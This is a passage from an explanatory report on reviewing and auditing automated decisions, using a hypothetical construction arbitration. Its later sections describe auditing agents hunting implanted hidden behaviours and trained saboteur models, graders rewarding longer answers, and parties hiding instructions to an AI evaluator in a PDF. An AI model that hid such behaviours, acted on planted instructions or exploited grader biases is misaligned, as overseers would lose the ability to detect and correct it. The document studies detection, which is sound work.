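The crew leader has given it such a reason. Of the 400 claims, 40 involve work away from the site. The software differs from the panel on 12 of these (30 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 18 to 45 percent) and on 20 of the other 360 (less than 6 percent). The companies knew to check this type of claim before they saw any numbers. A provider that instead searched through 50 types would find one that looked bad by luck.

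Worse, in 11 of the 12 off-site disagreements, the software found against a claimant whom the panel would have paid, a net tilt of 25 percentage points against claimants. In the remaining 360 claims, the tilt slightly favored claimants, so the overall tilt was zero. If the subcontractor's own chance of winning fell by 25 points, it would lose 10,000 dollars on average, about three times what it saves by using the software.

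Because the agreement requires a separate finding on each question, the companies can see that most of the software's errors were about the hours worked. They give that question to the arbitrator, who will count the hours herself from the timesheets and the workshop's records. The software may still analyse whether the contractor ordered the extra work and whether the original price covered it.

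## Setting up review and appeal

The arbitrator will count the hours herself, but the software still analyses whether the site manager's email was an order. Suppose its analysis persuades her and the subcontractor wins, but the contractor wants to appeal because it believes she and the software both misread the email. Before they sign, the companies have to settle whether anyone will hear such an appeal, what that person will look at, and who will pay that person.

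### What an ordinary appeal would miss

An appeal court normally reviews the first judge's reasons for mistakes, such as a rule that doesn't apply or a finding that no evidence supports, rather than trying the case again. On the facts it usually defers to the trial judge, who saw the witnesses testify. This works because a judge's written reasons usually reflect, at least in part, why she decided as she did. If she misunderstood a contract, her reasons will probably show it.

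An automated evaluator may give no reasons for its verdict, or may give plausible reasons that were not the actual cause. When researchers repeatedly gave a model the same split federal appeals, it produced opposite answers, and a legal expert found nothing unsound in them. A court that checked only the model's reasons would have upheld both answers. The court would also have little reason to defer to the software on the facts, because it can read the same documents itself. An appeal that checks only the reasons is still a useful first step because it catches invented cases and bad arithmetic, but neither outcome should reassure the contractor much.

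Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that whether people accept an authority depends partly on whether its decisions can get a credible second look. Where nobody can explain each decision, he suggests publishing stable principles for the system, sending short letters in plain language, and giving people a predictable way to contest the result. He is writing about whether people regard an authority as rightful, and a complaints office might persuade them of that without correcting any verdicts. Review also has to find wrong verdicts. Reviewers can do this without relying on the stated reasons by deciding the case again, checking how the system produced the verdict, or sampling verdicts that nobody challenged.

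### Deciding the case again

In a fresh decision, a new evaluator decides the case from the file without relying on the first verdict. The easiest way to ensure this is not to show her that verdict. In the building dispute, each company could give the second lawyer one page about the email, written so that she can't tell who won. She records her answer before anyone compares it with the first verdict.

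The companies also need a rule for what happens when the two verdicts differ. If the second verdict replaces the first, the error rate after review is that of the second evaluator. Replacing software that errs in 8 percent of cases with a lawyer who errs in 10 percent therefore raises the error rate. The companies could instead call in a third evaluator to break the tie. If all three err in 8 percent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority on a yes-or-no question is wrong only 1.8 percent of the time, and the third evaluator is needed in about 15 percent of cases.

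Two evaluators' mistakes are rarely unrelated, particularly when the second evaluator is another AI system. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their mistakes with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right about 92 percent of the time on one test. Yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together.

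The researchers convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. The three frontier models' majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, slightly above their average accuracy.

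In the building dispute, if two AI systems each err in 8 percent of cases and their errors have that same correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were unrelated. When the second system agrees with the first, the chance that the first verdict is wrong falls only from 8 percent to about 5. The systems disagree in about 6.5 percent of cases, and the first is wrong in half of those. A second system is therefore poor at deciding appeals but quite good at flagging cases for human review. A person who read only the cases on which the systems disagreed would see about 40 percent of the first system's errors.

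Switching vendors may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. But in newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation among frontier models from different providers was almost the same as among Google's own models. Mixing frontier models with much weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but the majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone.

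Schools have particular reason to be careful about sending appeals to a second automated judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared machine and human marks on several tasks, including essays by learners of English. On weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, four automated judges averaged 0.38 with each other on the essays and only 0.18 with the human marks. Some of that difference may reflect marking conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric. But a pupil who appealed from one of these judges to another would often have received the same wrong mark.

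A human reviewer can have the same biases as the software. Her main advantage is that she can look outside the file. One question to the crew leader revealed the workshop five miles away, which could not have been found by reviewing the photographs again.

### Checking the process record

A fresh decision can't show whether the companies got the evaluator they agreed to. The provider might have replaced the model, or an employee might have added a sentence to the instructions. The process record should reveal either change, provided nobody can secretly edit it.

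A hash function helps with this. It turns a file of any size into a short string, which has 64 characters in the common SHA-256 version. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. Before the case begins, the provider makes a hash commitment by hashing the model's weights, the instructions and the settings, and sending the strings to both companies. If the companies later disagree, a neutral expert hashes the files that the provider hands over and checks that the strings match, so the companies never need to see the weights.

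If the provider committed to a sealed verdict by hashing a short sentence such as "award 27,000 dollars", the contractor could discover the amount by hashing the same sentence with every amount up to 40,000 until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence before hashing it and revealing the number only later. Each log entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so that altering one entry breaks the chain from there on. The provider could still rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless it had already sent the latest hash to both companies.

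Matching hashes prove that the files haven't changed, but not that those files produced the verdict, so the expert also replays the case by running the committed model on the committed instructions and documents. One different answer is weak evidence of a problem, since large models can vary between runs. But if the subcontractor won the recorded verdict and loses 19 of 20 replays, the provider should have to explain the difference. The agreement must also require the provider to keep the old version runnable for as long as either company can challenge the award.

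A cryptographic proof can connect the files to the verdict directly. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to make automated decisions accountable. They proposed that the decision-maker commit to its rule in advance and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. Anyone could then use the proof to check that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gave this result, without learning anything else about the rule. The decision-maker would therefore no longer be able to cite trade secrecy as a reason for refusing to show that it had treated everyone the same way.

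These proofs are practical for a small formula, such as the spreadsheet that set care budgets in Idaho, but they take a lot of computation for language models. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later methods may well be faster, but frontier models are generally much larger, and software that reads every exhibit runs its model many times per case. For a 40,000 dollar claim, a neutral expert with the right to replay the case is probably the cheaper check. As a compromise, the companies could use a processor that signs a statement of which software it ran, though they would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

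Even a flawless proof shows only that the agreed system decided the agreed case. The system may still have misread the photographs. The process check therefore needs its own remedy. If the provider used the wrong version of the software or left out an exhibit, the verdict is set aside and the case is decided again, even if the verdict was correct, because the companies never agreed to accept that evaluator's mistakes.

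### Auditing verdicts that nobody appealed

So far every review has started with a complaint, and many people with wrong verdicts never complain. Very few patients appealed the nH Predict denials, for example. People who benefit from a mistake, such as a pupil whose essay deserved three points but received five, have even less reason to report it.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 win. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. If a reviewer reads 299 of those denials, chosen at random, and finds 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 14 percent, so roughly 700 to 1,400 of the claims that were never appealed should probably have been paid.

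The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the auditor wants to catch. If a share *e* of verdicts is wrong, the chance that *n* random verdicts include no error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, that must be 5 percent or less, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*)

This means the auditor would have to read 59 verdicts if 5 percent are wrong, 299 if 1 percent are, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are.

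An auditor who reads 59 verdicts and finds nothing wrong can report that the error rate is probably below 5 percent, but not that the system makes no errors. This assumes that she recognizes every mistake. If she misses half of them, she needs to read 119 verdicts without finding a mistake to reach the same conclusion. As in the accuracy test, she should also draw extra cases from types that already look doubtful, such as claims for work away from the site.

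The provider shouldn't choose the sample or know it in advance. It can hash the complete list of verdicts, then use a public lottery draw to select which ones the auditor reads. If the provider handles 1,000 disputes a year and a construction lawyer charges $1,500 a case, reading 59 costs $88,500, or $88.50 per dispute. Reading 299 would cost almost $450 per dispute. The companies could reasonably pay for 59 readings as part of the provider's fee, but they might balk at paying for 299.

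### Which cases are worth a second decision?

If *p* is the error rate before review, *q* the rate after it, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the review, a review pays when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

Suppose review reduces the share of wrong awards from 8 percent to 5 percent. With $40,000 at stake, a review is worth at most 0.03 × $40,000, or $1,200. A second lawyer who charges $1,500 to decide the whole case again is therefore too expensive to use every time. The limit is $150 on a $5,000 claim and $12,000 on a $400,000 claim.

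The value of *q* depends on two things about the reviewer. She corrects some share *d* of the wrong verdicts and spoils some share *b* of the right ones:

*q* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

A reviewer who corrects half the wrong verdicts and overturns about 1.1 percent of the right ones lowers the error rate from 8 percent to 5 percent. If she overturned more than about 4.3 percent of the right ones, she would add more errors than she removed, because right verdicts far outnumber wrong ones.

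The rate also varies widely by type of case. It averages 8 percent, but the software disagreed with the panel on 30 percent of claims for work away from the site. If review cuts that to 10 percent, it is worth 8,000 dollars a case, which justifies the lawyer's fee. Review is also worth the fee when repeated runs produce different winners or the two companies' documents contradict each other.

The formula counts an error as a loss of the full 40,000 dollars, as the wronged company would, but a wrong award mostly moves money from one company to the other. The loser will therefore appeal whenever its own chance of winning justifies the fee, even if the review costs more than it is worth to the two companies together. Other people may lose far more than the sum in dispute. The crew leader, for example, could lose her career over a few thousand dollars' worth of hours.

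The formula also leaves out effects beyond the single case. Finding one mistake may reveal a flaw in thousands of other verdicts, and a party that expects a second reader has less reason to hide instructions to the evaluator in a PDF. Both effects are reasons to review somewhat more than the formula indicates. Delay is a reason to review less, since a subcontractor waiting for its money may prefer a slightly worse answer this month. Finally, any errors made by the panel that measured *p* and *q* carry over into the formula's result.

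The companies agree on a narrow right of review as their tenth term. Within 14 days of the award, either company may ask a second construction lawyer, who does not know the arbitrator's answer, to decide one of the three questions again. This review costs $600. If the second lawyer disagrees with the arbitrator, a third lawyer decides. Whoever asked for the review pays for it unless the answer changes.

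### Escalation by confidence

A provider with thousands of cases would prefer the system to pick out the doubtful ones. In confidence-based escalation, the evaluator gives each verdict a confidence score, and verdicts below a threshold go to a person or a stronger system. The provider can use the review formula to set the threshold. Suppose a review costs $600, $40,000 is at stake, and the reviewer errs in 5 percent of cases. Review is then worth its cost whenever the evaluator's chance of error exceeds 5 percent plus 600/40,000, or 6.5 percent, so the system should escalate every verdict with confidence below 93.5 percent.

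That only works if a model with 93.5 percent confidence is right 93.5 percent of the time, and language models tend to be overconfident. To address this, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, gave the model examples of how several human annotators had judged other cases. They had it judge the new case once with each annotator's examples, and used the level of agreement among those judgments as its confidence. With GPT-4-turbo, this cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by at least half on the two datasets they tested.

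They then set the threshold by comparing the model's verdicts with human ones on a few hundred cases. They started from the strictest threshold and relaxed it step by step, stopping before a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts exceeded the target. For example, if the building companies want at most 5 percent disagreement and will tolerate a 10 percent chance of missing that target, 5 disagreements in 200 accepted verdicts would pass, but 6 would fail, even though the observed rate would be only 3 percent.

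Jung and colleagues tested their method with a target of 90 percent agreement with people on which of two summaries was better. The method met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 trials and gave a verdict on 55.7 percent of cases. When they instead chose the threshold from GPT-4-turbo's observed error rate, with no safety margin, they covered slightly more cases but met the target in fewer than half of the trials.

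The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts as a group and depends on future cases resembling the test cases. It covers agreement with the human majority, which can be wrong. The cases the system declined were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with their majority about 82 percent of the time on those cases, compared with about 90 percent on the ones it accepted. A reviewer who errs in 5 percent of all cases will therefore probably err more often in the ones sent to her.

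More recently, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems, using Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev's confidence fell below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra judged the case independently and its verdict replaced Jev's. The researchers fixed the thresholds before they saw the results. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the cost of using both models relative to sending every case to GPT-6 Astra.

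| Test | Jev alone correct | GPT-6 alone correct | Combination correct | Cases escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences, 1,340 pairs | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 25 | 27 |
| Hard questions with checkable answers, 270 pairs | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 65 | 67 |
| Live test on knowledge, maths, code and instructions, 400 pairs | 78.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 68 | 69 |
| Live test on further hard questions, 170 pairs | 70.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89 | 91 |

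Across the first two tests, the combination escalated 31 percent of 1,610 pairs and beat GPT-6 by 0.9 percentage points at 41 percent of its cost. In the live tests, it exactly matched GPT-6 but escalated 74 percent of pairs. The method relied less on the first evaluator when that evaluator was weak, which a careful buyer would want, although it saves less money.

Providers have to set the threshold using local cases. Li and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold from samples of various sizes. When the rule relied on the observed loss of accuracy, the loss exceeded the permitted two points in 40 to 50 percent of draws. With a cautious rule like Jung's and 96 labelled cases, it did so in about 5 percent. Most providers can label a hundred cases.

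Rao and Callison-Burch are much less optimistic about escalating from one machine to another. They found that where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96 percent of the verdicts from three low-priced language models repeated its errors, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been unrelated. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated the errors too. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, escalating from Jev to the low-priced models never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

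The two studies differ partly in what counted as correct. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used human ratings of essays and conversations, which machines may rate similarly to one another but differently from people. Many of the hard questions in the other study had answers that a stronger model could work out, and there GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Escalating to a stronger model may therefore help with the arithmetic in a construction claim, but it may do little to settle whether "fine by me if the price covers it" is an order, so a person should decide that question.

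Confident errors never reach the second evaluator. At a confidence of 90 percent or more, Jev was wrong on 1.8 percent of the ordinary pairs and 5.7 percent of the hard ones. In another test, each pair contained a right and a wrong answer. At the same confidence level, Jev's error rate was 1.5 percent when the right answer was written more elaborately and 7.9 percent when the wrong answer was. In a dispute, the company with the better-paid lawyer usually files the more elaborate document, so Jev could wrongly rule against its opponent with high confidence, and the case would not be escalated. On long answers with no reference text to check them against, Jev was right only slightly more than half the time, though its average confidence was 91 percent.

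A provider that relies on escalation therefore also needs to audit a random sample of its most confident verdicts, and to let the losing party request a review whatever the score. Li and colleagues advise against leaving consequential decisions solely to any automated judge, and point out that a judge like Jev gives no explanation a user could audit.

### How human reviewers go wrong

Most of these arrangements rely on a person for the final check, and people are often bad at checking machines. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about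 80 and 20 percent of the time.

Reviewers who do override an automated verdict may do so in the wrong cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10 percent performed better. Some judges' discretion was therefore valuable, but a rule requiring a human in every case would mostly have relied on judges who performed worse than the algorithm.

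Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He fears that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies blame the reviewer. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. It seems fair to require the same of an arbitration provider.

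A fault in a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania caused it to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could form their own view from other information, such as what callers had told them.

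This suggests giving reviewers information that the system didn't have and asking for their answer before they see the system's. They also need time and freedom to disagree. An employee whose target is to stay within 1 percent of a tool's predictions isn't reviewing them. An operator can test its reviewers by mixing 20 practice files with verdicts known to be wrong into their ordinary work. A reviewer who confirms 15 of them corrects a quarter of the errors she sees. The operator can use that figure in the review formula instead of an optimistic guess.

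### California's duty to corroborate

California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require human review of some automated employment decisions from 1 July 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision using the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work products or witness interviews. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

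The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. She can also ask for a meaningful description of her data that the system used. In enforcement proceedings over the duty to corroborate, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation.

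This is better than requiring a signature, because it tells the reviewer what to do and what follows if she can't do it, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system. Its weakness is the word "or", which means a reviewer may corroborate the output from the same data that misled the system. If the subcontractor wanted to dismiss the crew leader, its reviewer could look at the same photographs of the empty site, agree with the software and comply with the statute. Only an interview or the workshop's records would reveal the mistake, and the law allows the reviewer to use them but doesn't require it.

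The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's June analysis, *SB 947* (2026), describes an earlier version of the bill that required the reviewer to investigate independently. The enacted text does not include that requirement. Legislators also removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages, as the drafts on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. According to the National Law Review, a bill of the same name that was vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

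Employers may also argue about the meaning of "primarily", which the statute doesn't define. A manager who read a score and then wrote two paragraphs of her own could describe the score as one factor among several, as the sentencing judge in Wisconsin did. The burden of proof makes that argument harder to win here. The law would be stronger still if it required the reviewer to record her view before seeing the score, as the building companies already require of their arbitrator.

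### When one flaw affects many verdicts

Suppose the provider had decided 10,000 disputes before anyone noticed the problem with off-site work. If a tenth of them involved such work and the test results are typical, about 275 claimants lost cases that a panel would have decided in their favor. At 40,000 dollars each, they lost about 11 million dollars in total, and most of them don't know that anything went wrong.

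When a version of the evaluator proves faulty, the provider must first find the affected files, which is impossible without process records that show which version decided which dispute. It can then rerun those files on a corrected version at little cost. The corrected version may share the old one's faults, so the provider shouldn't let it settle the disputes, but can use its results to decide which files a person reads first. An auditor should still sample the files whose verdicts didn't change.

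Leaving every victim to appeal separately would reproduce the problem with nH Predict on a larger scale. Massachusetts faced this after Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory, admitted falsifying test results, which put more than 20,000 convictions in doubt. In 2017 the state's highest court ordered prosecutors to list the cases they could and would retry without the tainted evidence and to drop the rest. It refused to cancel all the convictions at once or to wait for each defendant to come forward. The order made the institution that had relied on the bad evaluator do the work, and any case it did not list was resolved in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 cases.

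Some mistakes allow a simpler remedy. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its annual visa lottery and drew again, because a programming error had favoured people who applied in the first two days. It could do this because nobody had received a visa yet, although the redraw was hard on the roughly 22,000 people who had already learned they had won. England could give every student the higher of two grades because raising one student's grade didn't formally lower another's.

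Arbitration awards are harder to undo because money has changed hands. A contractor that won two years ago has closed its accounts and may have paid the sum out to its owners. Under the federal Act, the loser normally has only three months to challenge an award, and a flaw discovered later may not fit any of the permitted grounds. Reopening every award would also destroy the finality that both sides paid for. The provider is a fairer source of compensation, since it sold the same faulty evaluator to all of them. Spread over 10,000 disputes, 11 million dollars comes to 1,100 dollars each, about a third of what the subcontractor expects to save by using the software. If a provider can't afford to insure against this, its discount leaves some customers to bear the losses later.

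Abiri asks for remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. A provider that pays 275 claimants but keeps using the same model corrects only the outcomes, while one that quietly releases a better version corrects only the rule. The companies require both in an eleventh term. The provider must keep the process record for six years, tell both companies if it discovers a flaw that could have changed their award, and stop using the software on that type of question until an outside test shows the flaw is gone. It must also pay for a fresh decision. If that decision favours the original loser, the provider pays the difference and the original winner keeps the money.

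## Relying on AI systems to grade and audit other AI systems

Under the eleventh term, the provider must stop using its software on off-site work until an outside test shows that the flaw is gone. Suppose it has now corrected the software. It can't reuse the 40 off-site claims from the first test, because its engineers studied them to make the correction. Having three construction lawyers decide 40 new claims would cost 180,000 dollars, at 1,500 dollars per lawyer per claim. The provider therefore proposes using a second AI system as an auditor, which would probe the software overnight and report whether the flaw is still there. AI developers have used automated graders and auditors on their own models for several years, so there is some evidence about how reliable such a report would be.

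### Who relies on the verdict, and who agreed to it

Developers use these verdicts to train models and decide whether to release them. Benchmark results inform OpenAI's decisions on deployment and safety, according to the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Outsiders also rely on them. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used one programming benchmark to chart AI progress on a public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Regulators and the public have less direct access to the evidence. AI companies have supplied most of the details about the technology and its risks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

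A provider and an auditor can agree on what a pass means between them, for example that the fee is due and neither will reopen the question. If the auditor passes software that still treats an empty site as proof of idleness, the crew leader may again be labeled dishonest in the next award. She made no promise to accept the audit, so she has as much right to dispute that award as if there had been no audit.

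The provider and the auditor may also reach an agreement that benefits only themselves. Suppose further delay would cost the provider 50,000 dollars. A remaining flaw would cost claimants 11 million dollars, of which the provider expects to repay 500,000, because most of its customers have no term like the eleventh. The provider gains by releasing the software whenever the chance of a remaining flaw is below 10 percent (50,000/500,000). If it counted everyone's losses, it would release only when that chance was below about half a percent. An auditor that the provider chooses and pays has little reason to insist on the lower threshold.

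A regulator can accept an auditor on the public's behalf. The people at risk still haven't consented, so the regulator's justification is its legal authority. The regulator also has to test the auditor, because the people at risk can't do so themselves.

### From a model's answer to a score

The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a benchmark score as a function of the model, the settings, the harness (the code that gives the model its tasks and tools) and the scoring. Changing any of these can change the score. The scorer may be a program that runs tests or compares the answer with a stored one. Such a program is consistent, but it may give zero to a correct answer in an unexpected format. A language model used as the scorer handles unexpected answers better, but it can be biased and its marks can vary between runs.

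In training, the score changes the model itself. A common method has the model write several answers to the same question, scores each one and subtracts the average:

*A_i* = *r_i* − mean(*r*)

Here *r_i* is the score of answer *i*. Training makes answers with a positive *A_i* more likely and those with a negative *A_i* less likely. Suppose the arbitration software drafts four equally sound awards, and the grader gives three of them 7 points but gives the fourth 9 because it is longer. The average is 7.5, so *A_i* is +1.5 for the long award and −0.5 for each of the others. After thousands of such steps, the software will tend to write long awards. The same grading error on a benchmark would mislead people who read the score but would not change the software.

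### What auditing agents find

Unlike a grader, which needs a standard written in advance, an auditor may have to look for faults that nobody has listed. An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model, called the target. It converses with the target, guesses at a hidden habit, and designs further conversations to test the guess. Some agents can also search the target's training data or examine its internal activity. The agent then writes a report.

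Researchers test AI auditing agents by deliberately training a fault into a model and checking whether the agent finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes three agents. One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. With only ten cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent. Another built tests for behaviours that a researcher named, and 88 percent of its tests measured the intended behaviour.

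The third agent did much worse on a harder task, the "auditing game", in which the auditor must work out the target's hidden objective. Three of four human teams had managed this in an earlier exercise. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations.

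The value of a clean report depends on the auditor's detection rate. Suppose one in ten corrected versions still has its flaw, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 70 percent of flaws, a clean report lowers the chance that a flaw remains from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If it detects 13 percent, a clean report lowers that chance only to about 9 percent.

A newer experiment, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), also looked at false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but with so few models it is also compatible with catching only 44 percent of such saboteurs, or with false alarms on up to 66 percent of harmless models. The researchers had also trained the saboteurs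 to act against Anthropic without training them to hide it, and a model that concealed its aims would presumably be harder to catch.

Anthropic has since released a larger collection of test cases, described in *AuditBench* (2026). It contains 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours and comes with an auditing agent whose tools researchers can vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the agent has succeeded. This is much easier than the agent's own task, because Sonnet is given the true behaviour and told to reject vague answers. But one of the prompts tells the agent that somebody has definitely planted a behaviour. That encourages the agent to name one, so its answers reveal little about how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

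VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* points out that nobody can easily confirm that an audit has caught everything. Implanting faults helps because researchers then know what the agent should find, but it can't show how well the agent finds faults that arose by accident and that no researcher has thought of.

### Tests that rejected correct answers

The best-documented failure of automated grading involved the ordinary test programs used in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies the tests that failed before the original programmer's repair, as well as tests that check whether anything else has broken. The model doesn't receive the tests, but anyone can download them.

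By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent).

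In 35.5 percent of the 138 coding tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one task, the tests called a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the bug report. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults.

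If nobody could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent, and the best models were already close to that score. Some also passed problems they shouldn't have been able to, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning recalled a setting from the published release notes of a later version of the software. The tests had been failing good solutions and rewarding models for what they remembered.

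Engineers had already checked this benchmark in 2024. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and they kept the 500 they thought sound. In the later audit, engineers could use o3's failures to decide where to look. Reviewing a test before it is used therefore doesn't replace reviewing it again after surprising results.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One contributor to the discussion reported going through the whole benchmark and finding 15 to 24 percent of the problems unsolvable. He had raised this with the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

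OpenAI later audited the 731 public problems in Pro and reached a similar conclusion. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents then ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment on each problem and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, forming their own views before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

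The best score on Pro had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the problems were broken, at least 10 percent were both broken and passed. The engineers chose lax tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. That difference is a reason to keep people in such audits. The engineers reviewed only problems that the filter had flagged, so the true number of lax tests may be higher. Lax tests also attract less attention than tests that wrongly fail good work, because developers have less reason to investigate a pass.

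Anyone could have opened the tests and seen a function name that the bug report didn't contain, since no neural network or trade secret was involved. The Center for AI Safety checked its own setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, but two organizations running the same broken tests in the same way will get the same score. Developers had little reason to check the tests while their scores were rising, and the outsider who did check them could not make anyone respond. If the companies want somebody to read the AI auditor's test cases, they will have to assign a specific person to do it and pay for the work.

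### When a developer's own model is the judge

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from the company's R&D Automation Index. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

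Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Slack messages and other internal records to grade work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI counts as leading, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The measured share of AI-led work depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. If Claude had wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share would be about 19 percent. The February figure is some evidence against an error that large, because the error alone would have pushed it above 1 percent if much of the work was already at AL3 then and the same model rated both months.

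It isn't obvious whether a biased rater would push the figure up or down, because a high figure advertises Claude but also alarms people who worry about AI systems that build their successors. To address such doubts, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own staff, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators will check measurements like this one.

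An assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows the value and limits of such access. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. KSL reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", which an outsider could see only by comparing the report with private data.

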